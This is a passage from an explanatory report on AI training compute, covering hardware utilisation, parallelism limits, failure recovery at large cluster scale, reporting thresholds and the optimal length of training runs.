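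Averages over many ordinary jobs are probably the best guide to everyday practice, since developers of training software have a reason to publish their best results. Pedersen and colleagues report that a separate review of several of Nvidia's internal clusters found an average MFU of about 20 percent over two weeks, though only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU. They describe 35 to 50 percent as the healthy range. The 40 percent in the running example, which Pilz and colleagues also assumed for the largest runs, is therefore closer to good steady performance than to a typical average over a whole run.

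Utilisation does not appear to have been rising towards 100 percent. PaLM's 46.2 percent dates from 2022, and in 2024 ByteDance reported 55.2 percent for its MegaScale training system, with a dense 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. Both figures are higher than most of those from 2026. The comparison is imperfect because most of the recent models are mixtures of experts, which are harder to run efficiently, and the recent chips are several times faster.

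### Where the operations are lost

A chip has to move numbers from memory to its arithmetic circuits before it can multiply them. Once it has read a parameter, it can apply that parameter to every token in the batch, so larger batches allow more arithmetic per read. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, raising the batch size from one sequence to 128 increased average MFU from about 1 percent to between 28 and 44 percent, depending on the GPU.

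Even with large batches, chips spend much of their time on steps that involve little arithmetic. Matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 percent of the FLOP in a standard network layer but a smaller share of the running time. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, NVIDIA (2026) measured that share at about 70 percent in Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and less than 50 percent in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts. Perfecting matrix multiplication alone would not shorten the rest of the running time. DeepSeek-V3 does worse partly because it divides its tokens among hundreds of small experts, and small multiplications use the circuits less efficiently. Sorting tokens and sending them to the right expert adds about 9 percent to a layer's running time even after optimisation.

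Chips also have to exchange data. Developers try to hide the delay by calculating and communicating at the same time, but the two compete for the same parts of the chip. In one test by Tao and colleagues, moving tokens between experts took 14.8 percent of the running time. Hiding all of it would have raised throughput by up to 17 percent, but overlapping it with calculation slowed both and raised throughput by 1 percent.

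**Pipeline idle time.** Developers often divide a large network into stages, each a group of consecutive layers on its own chips. They split every batch into smaller portions that pass through the stages one after another, as on an assembly line. With S stages and M portions, the last stage has to wait for S − 1 intervals before its first portion arrives. The earlier stages have matching gaps at other points, so each is idle for

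(S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1)

of the time. With four stages, this is 25 percent for nine portions and 16 percent for 16, which matches the range of 15 to 25 percent in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Using more portions reduces the waiting, but if the batch stays the same size each portion becomes smaller and the multiplications less efficient.

**Uneven expert loads.** In a mixture of experts, some experts receive more tokens than others, so less busy chips must wait for the busiest ones. Zhai and colleagues found that the imbalance stayed below 1.2 times the even load in 97.1 percent of training steps but reached 2.6 times in the rest. Such a spike can also fill a chip's memory and crash the run. In a test on 512 chips, the existing software used for comparison reached 30.0 percent MFU when it left little memory spare, but each crash delayed the run by 284 seconds, about as long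 as 16 normal steps. If every spike caused a crash, 100 steps would take as long as 146, and MFU would fall to about 20 percent. A cautious setting that never crashed reached 24.6 percent.

**Recomputation.** That cautious setting was slower because it recalculated all the activations to save memory. Tao and colleagues measured the effect of recomputation on four B300s, using the same model and data with and without it. Recomputing every layer reduced peak memory use by 25 percent and throughput by 21 percent. MFU also falls by 21 percent, because it does not count the repeated operations. Beam's pre-training did not need recomputation, but Reflection used it throughout reinforcement learning with long texts.

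In reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers one token at a time. The chips have to reread the active parameters from memory for each new token, so their arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300 chips for Beam and assigned 3.9 to 5.4 chips to generating answers for every chip that updated the model, so only 16 to 20 percent of the chips were doing the updates.

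Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model generated every token once and trained on all of them, each generating chip would perform about a twelfth to a sixteenth as many useful operations per second as a training chip. This estimate ignores the time spent reading prompts and tool output, and any answers the developer discards, but it suggests an MFU measured only on the training chips would greatly overstate the utilisation of the whole cluster. The training chips can also sit idle, because some tasks involve long sequences of tool use and the update has to wait for enough finished answers.

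Part of the loss comes from software that developers can improve. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared training frameworks on identical hardware and workloads, and found that one could be up to three times slower than another even after tuning both. In a robotics project at Nvidia, Pedersen and colleagues traced low utilisation to a debugging option left switched on. Removing it made hardware utilisation 2.5 times as high.

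### The gain from perfect utilisation

If the example cluster went from 40 to 100 percent utilisation, its throughput would rise by a factor of 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5. A 90-day run would then use 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^26, or the developer could finish the original run in 36 days. Reaching the same throughput at 40 percent utilisation would take 150,000 more chips.

Compared with the growth in training compute, this is a modest gain. At 5x a year, training compute grows by a factor of 2.5 in

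ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5 = 0.57 years,

or about seven months. The gain is larger for clusters that start from a lower level, but because growth is exponential it is never worth much more than a year or so for the values reported above.

| Starting utilisation | Gain from reaching 100% | Equivalent time at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0x | 5 months |
| 40% | 2.5x | 7 months |
| 35% | 2.9x | 8 months |
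| 21% (Beam, steady) | 4.8x | 12 months |
| 12.8% (Beam, whole run) | 7.8x | 15 months |

The developer can also make this gain only once. If utilisation rose steadily from 40 to 100 percent over five years, it would contribute 1.2x a year to the growth in training compute and nothing afterwards. If it grew 1.1x a year, the slight trend in Epoch AI's 22 models, it would take nearly ten years to reach 100 percent.

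The practical limit is lower than 100 percent, because chips often cannot run at full speed even when they only multiply matrices. The H100's official 16-bit peak is calculated for matrix circuits running at 1,830 MHz. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, the chip lowered its clock speed to an average of 1,352 MHz to stay within its power and temperature limits. At that speed, the circuits could deliver at most 74 percent of peak even if they were active in every cycle.

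With a limit of 74 percent, the example cluster could increase its throughput by a factor of 1.85, or about 4.6 months of growth at 5x a year, and its 90-day run would reach 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach that limit, a cluster would have to eliminate every other loss. The limit also isn't general, because clock speed depends on the chip, the cooling and the workload. A developer at 40 percent could more realistically aim to match MegaScale's 55 percent, which would increase throughput by a factor of 1.4, or about two and a half months of growth.

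### Why the ceiling depends on the number format

A chip's peak throughput is higher for numbers with fewer bits. The GB200's peak is 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and 10^16 at 4 bits, according to *LatentMoE* (2026).

Many developers who train with numbers shorter than 16 bits still calculate MFU against the 16-bit peak, which makes speeds easy to compare. MFU can then exceed 100 percent, as Hu points out, although none of the measured values did. The theoretical limit would be 400 percent on a GB200 that trained entirely with 4-bit numbers. Hu's model ran at 63 to 88 percent of the 16-bit peak in 4-bit training, depending on the software and the version of the format, compared with 44 percent in 16-bit training.

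The fastest version processed 2.0 times as many tokens per second as the 16-bit one, but its utilisation, measured against the 4-bit peak, was only 22 percent, half the 16-bit figure. When multiplication is faster, other work, such as converting numbers to the short format, takes up a larger share of the time. Some parts of the model also stayed in 16-bit.

Short numbers can also reduce the model's quality. After 160 billion tokens, the fastest version had a training loss 6.5 percent higher than the 16-bit model. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, making up that difference would take about 3.5 times the compute, which is more than the gain in speed. Another version ran almost as fast, at 86 percent of the 16-bit peak. Its training loss was 2.1 percent higher than the 16-bit model's, but its loss on a separate set of texts was 0.3 percent lower. Hu trained each version only once,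 so small differences like these could be due to chance.

When a run mixes formats, no single peak in the data sheet applies. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak from the time the chip would need at full speed:

effective peak = total FLOP ÷ sum of (FLOP in each format ÷ peak for that format).

A GB200 has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit and 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 4-bit. If it performs half its operations in each, its effective peak is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 4, in units of 10^15 FLOP/s. A simple average of the two peaks would give 6.25, which is too high because the chip spends most of its time on the slower 16-bit operations.

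With this definition, a higher MFU does not always mean faster training. While looking for faults during a pre-training run on 6,144 GB200s, Nvidia's researchers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers alone. The speed stayed about the same, but the effective peak fell, so MFU rose.

The formula C = N × P × U × T gives the same total in any number format, as long as P and U both refer to that format. In the running example, a throughput of 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s is 40 percent of the 16-bit peak and 20 percent of an 8-bit peak twice as high. But perfect utilisation for 90 days would give 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit and 1.6 × 10^27 in 8-bit. In a breakdown of growth, that factor of two counts as faster chips, so including it in utilisation too would count the same gain twice.

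### An example from the 2023 US executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report clusters in a single data centre, with fast networking, that had a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Both thresholds were to apply until the government issued more detailed definitions.

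Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster exactly at the capacity threshold would reach the threshold for models in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. It would need 29 days at 40 percent utilisation, and about 90 days at the 12.8 percent that Beam achieved over its whole run. The example cluster has this capacity, and its 90-day run at 40 percent utilisation would use three times the threshold for models. A cluster half the size would fall below the capacity threshold but could train a reportable model in 58 days at 40 percent utilisation.

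The order covered "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a number format. A cluster would need 40,000 GB200s to reach the capacity threshold at their 16-bit peak, but only 10,000 at their 4-bit peak. A 16-bit training run on those 10,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation would take 116 days to reach 10^26 operations.

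## Why larger clusters are harder to keep busy

Utilisation drops as developers divide a training run among more chips, so doubling the chips cuts training time by less than the half implied by the formula for training compute. Each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, the steps of training still have to happen in order, and something in the cluster breaks more often. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, modelled the effect of adding chips for a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s. Spreading the model over eight times as many chips made training 3.75 times as fast, which more than doubles the chip-hours for the same result. Spreading it further gave no extra speed.

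### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of a step, the replicas add up their gradients, which give the direction to move each parameter. To do this, each replica receives about two numbers per parameter, however many replicas there are. If the batch stays the same size, doubling the replicas halves the arithmetic each one does per step but barely changes the amount of data it receives.

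Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. Each chip calculates part of a product, and the chips have to combine their parts after every one or two multiplications. Because these exchanges are so frequent, developers usually use tensor parallelism only between chips with very fast direct links, such as the eight GPUs in one server.

Pipeline parallelism divides the network into stages, which pass on only the activations at their boundaries. A newer schedule removes the pipeline's idle time by postponing part of the backward pass, if the developer splits the batch into about twice as many microbatches as there are stages. Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips and sends each token's activations to the chips that hold the chosen expert.

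Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how the total traffic grows under each method.

| Method | What it splits | What the chips exchange | Total traffic per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients, once per step | Grows almost in proportion to the number of replicas |
| Tensor | Matrices within a layer | Partial results, in every layer | Grows with the square root of the number of parts |
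| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | Activations, at stage boundaries | Grows almost in proportion to the number of stages |
| Expert | Experts within a layer | Activations, between layers | Levels off as the number of groups grows |

Using several methods moderately requires less network traffic than using one heavily, because the degrees of parallelism multiply to give the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, a language model trained with 64 replicas, eight pipeline stages and eight-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. In very large clusters, if network traffic is the only constraint, tensor parallelism should grow with the square root of the number of chips, and data and pipeline parallelism should each grow with the fourth root. A cluster 16 times as large would use four times as much tensor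 parallelism and twice as much of each of the other two.

The communication delay between GPUs grows with the distance between them. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a Meta cluster that occupies several neighbouring buildings. The delay between racks is 7 times as long as within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones of a building and 30 times between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each replica of the model in one building, so that only the exchange of gradients has to cross between buildings.

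### How the critical batch size limits data parallelism

Data parallelism splits each batch among replicas of the model, so the number of sequences in the batch limits the number of replicas. A batch of 16.8 million tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, contains 4,096 sequences and can supply at most 4,096 replicas, unless the developer also splits the sequences, which requires more communication. With 4,096 replicas on the example cluster of 100,000 chips, the developer would have to split each replica across about 24 chips using other forms of parallelism.

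Developers cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely. The gradient from a batch is an estimate based on a sample of the data, and once the estimate is accurate, more data barely improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + b₀ ÷ b)

Here b is the batch size and b₀ is the critical batch size. When the batch is one-tenth of the critical size, doubling it gives 83 percent more progress per step, so little of the extra data is wasted. When the batch is already at the critical size, doubling it gives only 33 percent more.

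Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved versions of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training. They trained each version for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 sequences, or 16.8 million tokens, with a similar pattern in both models. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice as the critical size rose, they trained the smaller model in 43 percent fewer steps and reached a slightly lower loss.

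In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data, not the size of the model. It grew as 17.75 × tokens^0.47. For the 52 trillion tokens of the example run, this would be about 50 million tokens, though that is a long extrapolation.

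It also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that the optimiser Muon keeps working well at much larger batches than AdamW, a standard choice. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), the optimiser SOAP gave the best results at small batches, and another, Shampoo, did so at the largest batch tested. Changing optimiser may therefore let developers use more data parallelism.

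Repeating data, by contrast, reduces the best batch size. When Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same billion tokens, the best batch was about a third to a fifth of the size that rules for fresh data predict. With enough time, a small batch on 16 GPUs reached a lower loss than a large batch on 64. Min extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens and got a run of 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. This is far beyond the scale of the experiments, and Min presents it only as an illustration. But if developers run short of new text, they may be less able to shorten training runs by adding chips.

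### The latency limit

Training is a sequence of steps, and each step passes through the model's layers in order. Each layer takes a minimum time, however many chips a developer has. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use these facts to calculate the largest training run that can be completed in a given time.

A simplified network has L blocks, each with two matrix multiplications. A training step must do 2L multiplications in sequence on the forward pass, then another 2L on the backward pass. The backward pass also includes a second set of multiplications, but these can run at the same time as its first set. If each multiplication takes at least τ seconds, including communication, a step takes at least 4Lτ seconds.

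The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size b. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, a model with W parameters makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20W tokens, which takes 20W ÷ b steps. The run length T must therefore satisfy

T ≥ (20W ÷ b) × 4Lτ, which gives W ≤ bT ÷ (80Lτ).

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set τ at 9 microseconds. About half of this is the shortest time they measured for a matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100, and the rest allows for the network. With 100 blocks, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with W = 440 trillion parameters. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes 6 × W × 20W = 120W² ≈ 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP, a limit that adding chips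 cannot raise.

A run at the limit would also leave most of its chips idle, because the schedule that finishes each step fastest leaves the pipeline mostly empty. To keep every block's chips busy, the developer has to split the batch into about 2L portions. Each chip then performs six multiplications per portion, two forward and four backward, so a step takes at least 12Lτ. This is three times as long as under the fastest schedule, so the largest possible model is a third of the size and takes a ninth of the training compute, or about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP.

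### When data movement leaves chips idle

Limited bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, reduces utilisation well before latency does. A server with eight H100s can perform about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and receive 2 × 10^11 of these numbers a second from other servers. To stay busy, it has to perform about 40,000 operations for every number it receives.

Suppose each server holds a square piece of each matrix, d numbers on a side, and processes tokens in portions of m. For each portion, it performs 12d²m operations and receives 8dm numbers, which is 1.5d operations per number. The piece therefore has to be at least 26,400 numbers wide to keep the server busy. Each portion also has to contain at least about 590 tokens, because the server must read the parameters from its own memory.

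These minimums cap the number of servers that can work on one model:

servers = (W ÷ 2d²) × (b ÷ 2Lm)

The first bracket is the number of servers that hold one replica, since each server stores two pieces of d² parameters. The second is the number of replicas, since each replica needs 2L portions of m tokens. Over the run, the servers together must perform the 120W² FLOP needed to train the model. For a three-month run with 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens, this gives a model of about 12.6 trillion parameters and 34 replicas of 9,100 servers each, or about 2.5 million H100s. The training compute is 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

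Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a fuller simulation that includes several levels of memory and network, lets batch size and depth grow with the model, and searches for the best combination of the four methods. They define the end of efficient scaling as the point where utilisation drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. Dense models on H100s again reach this point at 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The limit for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because arithmetic speed improved more than bandwidth between the A100 and the H100.

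They then simulated better hardware. The table shows the effect of extending NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between nearby GPUs, to a whole cluster.

| Hardware | Limit for dense models (FLOP) | Limit for mixtures of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Latency cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink speed across the cluster | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
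| Both | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and latency cut tenfold | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that specialised fast links already on sale in 2024 could raise the limit to about 10^30 FLOP, where latency begins to reduce utilisation. Money might run out first, because a run of that size would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

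Other things being equal, the real limits are probably lower than the model's, because the model leaves out chip failures and assumes that every expert receives the same number of tokens. The uncertainty is also large because most inputs are squared in the formulas, so a threefold error in the batch size changes the result ninefold.

### How run length, batch size and depth change the limits

For a given type of chip, both limits depend on the same combination of variables:

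maximum compute ∝ (b × T ÷ L)²

Doubling the run length therefore quadruples the maximum. The run lasts twice as long, and it can also use twice as many chips, because there is time to train a larger model, which the developer can divide among more of them.

| Run length | Compute at which utilisation starts to fall (FLOP) | H100s at that point | Latency limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 5 × 10^27 | 1.2 million | 5 × 10^30 |
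| 3 months | 2 × 10^28 | 2.5 million | 2 × 10^31 |
| 6 months | 8 × 10^28 | 5 million | 8 × 10^31 |
| 12 months | 3 × 10^29 | 10 million | 3 × 10^32 |

The formula also gives the shortest time in which a run of known size can be trained efficiently. This time grows with the square root of the run's compute, and is about 11 days for the example run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer who wanted to finish this run sooner could use several times as many chips before data movement became a serious problem.

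Doubling the batch or halving the number of layers would also quadruple the maximum. Training on more tokens per parameter lowers it, because a smaller model has less to divide and needs more steps. At 52 tokens per parameter, as in the example run, both limits would be lower than at 20 by a factor of 2.6. For mixtures of experts in which each token uses one expert, the maximum is also inversely proportional to the number of experts. Adding experts therefore raises the maximum only if the usable batch grows faster than the square root of their number.

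Batch size and depth both increase as models grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows as compute^(1/6), and they infer from DeepMind's models that depth grows at nearly the same rate, so their effects on utilisation almost cancel. If batches can grow faster, each increase in compute permits a larger batch, which in turn permits more compute. With the rule of Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI finds that utilisation starts to fall at 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. A still steeper rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which batch size grows as compute^0.33, raises the simulated threshold to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic.

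Making models shallower would help too, but researchers know little about how much model quality would suffer. The DeepMind models show how developers chose the number of layers, but not whether fewer layers would have worked as well.

### Evidence from real clusters

No known data centre is large enough to test the limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run, but evidence from smaller clusters supports the mechanism behind it. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) found that communication increasingly limits training as clusters grow, and that the effect is greater with newer chips.

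The losses can still be modest at thousands of chips. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how quickly computers complete set training tasks. *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* (Genkina) reports that entries in its 2025 test based on Llama 3.1 used 512 to 8,192 GPUs, and that speed increased with the number of GPUs at 90 percent of the ideal rate. An Nvidia director credited the company's Blackwell systems, which join 72 GPUs with NVLink. If the 90 percent covers the whole range, 16 times as many GPUs trained about 14 times as fast.

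At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues ran a dense model with several trillion parameters on 98,000 H100s at about 450 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU. If the model used 16-bit numbers, this would be 45 percent of peak, so a cluster of this size can exceed the running example's 40 percent while nothing is broken. Each step took about 20 seconds, which implies a batch of about 50 million tokens if the model had three trillion parameters. That is far more than the 4 million in the simple version of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation.

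Their full simulation already assumes larger batches, of about 27 million tokens for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. This is between the 16.8 million tokens at which Merrill and colleagues saw the critical batch size level off and the 105 million that Zhang and colleagues' rule would give. Both measurements come from small models, so the newer evidence could raise or lower the limit.

### What the largest data centre could train

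An H100's exact peak on 16-bit numbers is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If all 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 worked on one model for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, they would deliver

1.5 million × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

This is nine times the largest known training run and about a quarter of the compute at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall. Training in 8-bit, which doubles peak throughput, would bring the total to 9.2 × 10^27 FLOP at the same utilisation. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The same calculation then gives 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit, more than half the limit.

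The comparison is approximate because the limit applies to actual H100s. A site with fewer but faster chips would have its own limit, which depends on each chip's bandwidth relative to its speed.

### Failures and restarts

In ordinary synchronised training, one failed chip stops the whole run, because the others need its results. If chips fail independently, doubling their number halves the average time between failures. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the typical time between failures for one GPU at 80,000 to 100,000 hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would then lose one about once an hour, and network, disk and software faults would add to that.

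Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). A later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had a lower failure rate, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for a cluster of that size, which implies nearly three times as many failures per GPU.

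To avoid starting again from the beginning, developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the parameters and the optimiser's data. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. On average, that work is half the interval between checkpoints:

fraction of time lost ≈ (checkpoint interval ÷ 2 + restart time) ÷ time between failures

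With a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a 10-minute restart, a cluster loses 14 percent of its time if it fails every three hours, and half if it fails every 50 minutes. If it fails every 18 minutes, the run rarely reaches the next checkpoint.

Saving more often reduces the repeated work but can slow training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves at every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. It places backup copies on other machines in the cluster, so they don't have to be fetched from remote storage. Faster storage alone may not help much. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, saving used only 16 percent of the storage system's maximum write speed, and loading used 21.5 percent of its maximum read speed, because requests queued on the way.

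Restarts also take longer in larger clusters. At Meta, re-establishing connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes. Even after much optimisation, a full restart at this scale took up to 10 minutes.

Finding the fault can take longer still. At ByteDance, engineers usually locate a failure with a clear error message within 2 to 15 minutes, but one job that stopped without an error message took more than an hour and a half to diagnose. Another fault, in which GPUs produced wrong numbers without any warning, took more than eight hours of testing. Many stops are deliberate, and restarts to change code or data made up 17 percent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months.

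Developers can still keep clusters of up to about 32,000 GPUs running nearly all the time. Effective training time in the table is much the same as goodput.

| Cluster | Effective training time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | 97% | Three-month job |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | Recurring job |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs, full restarts | 44% | Calculated from 18 minutes between failures |
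| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs, partial restarts | 80% | Calculated from the same rate |

The 44 percent figure comes from losing 10 of every 18 minutes, which leaves 8, and does not account for time spent repeating work. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the same calculation would give 80 percent, even with full restarts.

Partial restarts let most of the cluster keep training after a failure. Meta divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas, so that when one fails, the other 11 continue with a smaller batch. The failed replica later copies the current parameters from a healthy one and rejoins. In every 18 minutes, the cluster would stop for 3 minutes, run at eleven-twelfths of full speed for 7 and at full speed for 8, so it would average 80 percent of full speed ((8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18).

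The 3-minute figure is somewhat optimistic. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately shut down a replica, the cluster stopped for about 3 minutes, then for another 100 seconds when the replica returned. Those times would give a result of about 71 percent. They had since found solutions for two causes of delay but had not yet repeated the test at full scale. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, losing and restoring replicas did not noticeably harm the final model.

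On these figures, tripling a cluster from 32,000 to about 98,000 GPUs would multiply useful output by only 1.4 with full restarts, and by about 2.5 with partial restarts at 80 percent.

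## The model of the longest worthwhile training run

A developer who cannot add more chips can still increase training compute by running the same cluster for longer. But hardware keeps improving, so a long enough computation finishes sooner if its owner waits and starts it on a faster computer. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when waiting is worthwhile.

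They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a job would take N months on a computer bought today. If the owner waits s months before buying, the new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast, and the job finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

A job that would take 41.2 months if started now takes 26 months if started a year later, so waiting finishes it in 38 months, about three months sooner. The same wait would delay a 20-month job, raising the total to 24.6 months.

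Setting the derivative of the finishing time to zero gives a best wait of 26 × ln(N ÷ 26) months. The 26 comes from 18 ÷ ln 2, the number of months computing power takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). Jobs that would take less than 26 months should start immediately. Larger jobs should wait until they would take 26 months, so no computation should run for longer than that.

The critical length depends on the pace of progress. According to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020), scientific computing centres often retired their systems after three years because new ones might be at least four times as fast for the same power, which is a doubling every 18 months. Processor clock speeds then stopped rising in about 2005, and by 2020 manufacturers often sold machines with five years of support. If the doubling time stretched to 36 months, the critical length would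 be 52 months. But graphics processors were still improving rapidly.

### The best length for a fixed finishing date

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) fixed the finishing date and budget of an AI training run and looked for the starting date that gives the most compute. Gottbrath and colleagues had instead fixed the size of the job and looked for the earliest finish.

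Let S be the starting date and T the finishing date, both in years. (In the formula for training compute, T stood for the run length, which here is T − S.) The developer spends the whole budget on chips at the start. If H(S) is the FLOP/s that a dollar buys on that date, the compute per dollar is

C = H(S) × (T − S).

A later start shortens the run but buys better chips. If hardware price-performance grows at a rate g, then H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS), where H₀ is its level at the beginning. The derivative of C with respect to S is

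dC/dS = H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1].

This is zero when T − S = 1 ÷ g. If more time than that remains before the deadline, the bracket is positive and waiting increases the total, but if less remains, waiting reduces it.

Sevilla and colleagues used a hardware growth rate of 0.281, or 1.32x a year, doubling every 2.46 years. The best run length is then 1 ÷ 0.281 ≈ 3.6 years. A developer with five years until the deadline who waits one year gets chips 1.32 times as good but uses them for four-fifths of the time, so total compute rises by about 6 percent (1.32 × 0.8 ≈ 1.06). With two years left, waiting a year would halve the run and cut total compute by about a third.

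The astronomers' figure of 26 months comes from the same formula, 1 ÷ g. Doubling every 18 months is a growth rate of 0.462 a year, and 1 ÷ 0.462 is 2.16 years, or about 26 months.

A factor that multiplies compute by the same number whatever the starting date does not affect the best run length. The best length is therefore the same for a budget of one million dollars or one billion, and for a utilisation of 20 or 40 percent. Sevilla and colleagues list breakdowns and bugs among the reasons for shorter runs, and mention that Meta's engineers could not train the language model OPT for more than one or two days at a time without a failure. In the formula, though, failures shorten the best run only if longer runs lose a larger share of their time to them, for example because a developer discovers a bug late and has to throw away months of work.

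### Better software and larger budgets

Hardware and algorithms both improve while a developer waits, and companies have kept raising their training budgets. If all three grow exponentially, the developer maximises their product multiplied by the remaining time, and the best run length is 1 divided by the sum of the three growth rates.

Sevilla and colleagues based their growth rate for software, 0.541, on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which found that efficiency improved 44-fold in seven years. To estimate the growth rate of budgets, they started with training compute, which had been doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31. They subtracted the 0.281 for hardware and attributed the remaining 1.03 to spending.

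| What improves while the developer waits | Combined growth rate | Growth per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 1.3x | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 0.281 + 0.541 = 0.822 | 2.3x | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 0.281 + 1.03 ≈ 1.31 | 3.7x | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budget | 0.281 + 0.541 + 1.03 ≈ 1.85 | 6.4x | 6.5 months |

When the model includes software, the developer maximises effective compute. Older copies of the analysis give 2.5 months for the last case because of an error that Epoch AI corrected in 2023.

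The budget rate is probably too high, because it includes the growth that came from longer runs. Sevilla and colleagues ignored that part because run length seemed to be rising only slowly in their few data points. A later estimate put the growth in run length at 1.4x a year, a rate of 0.34. Subtracting this from 1.31 would raise the limit with hardware and budgets from 9.1 months to about 12, and the limit with all three from 6.5 months to about 8.

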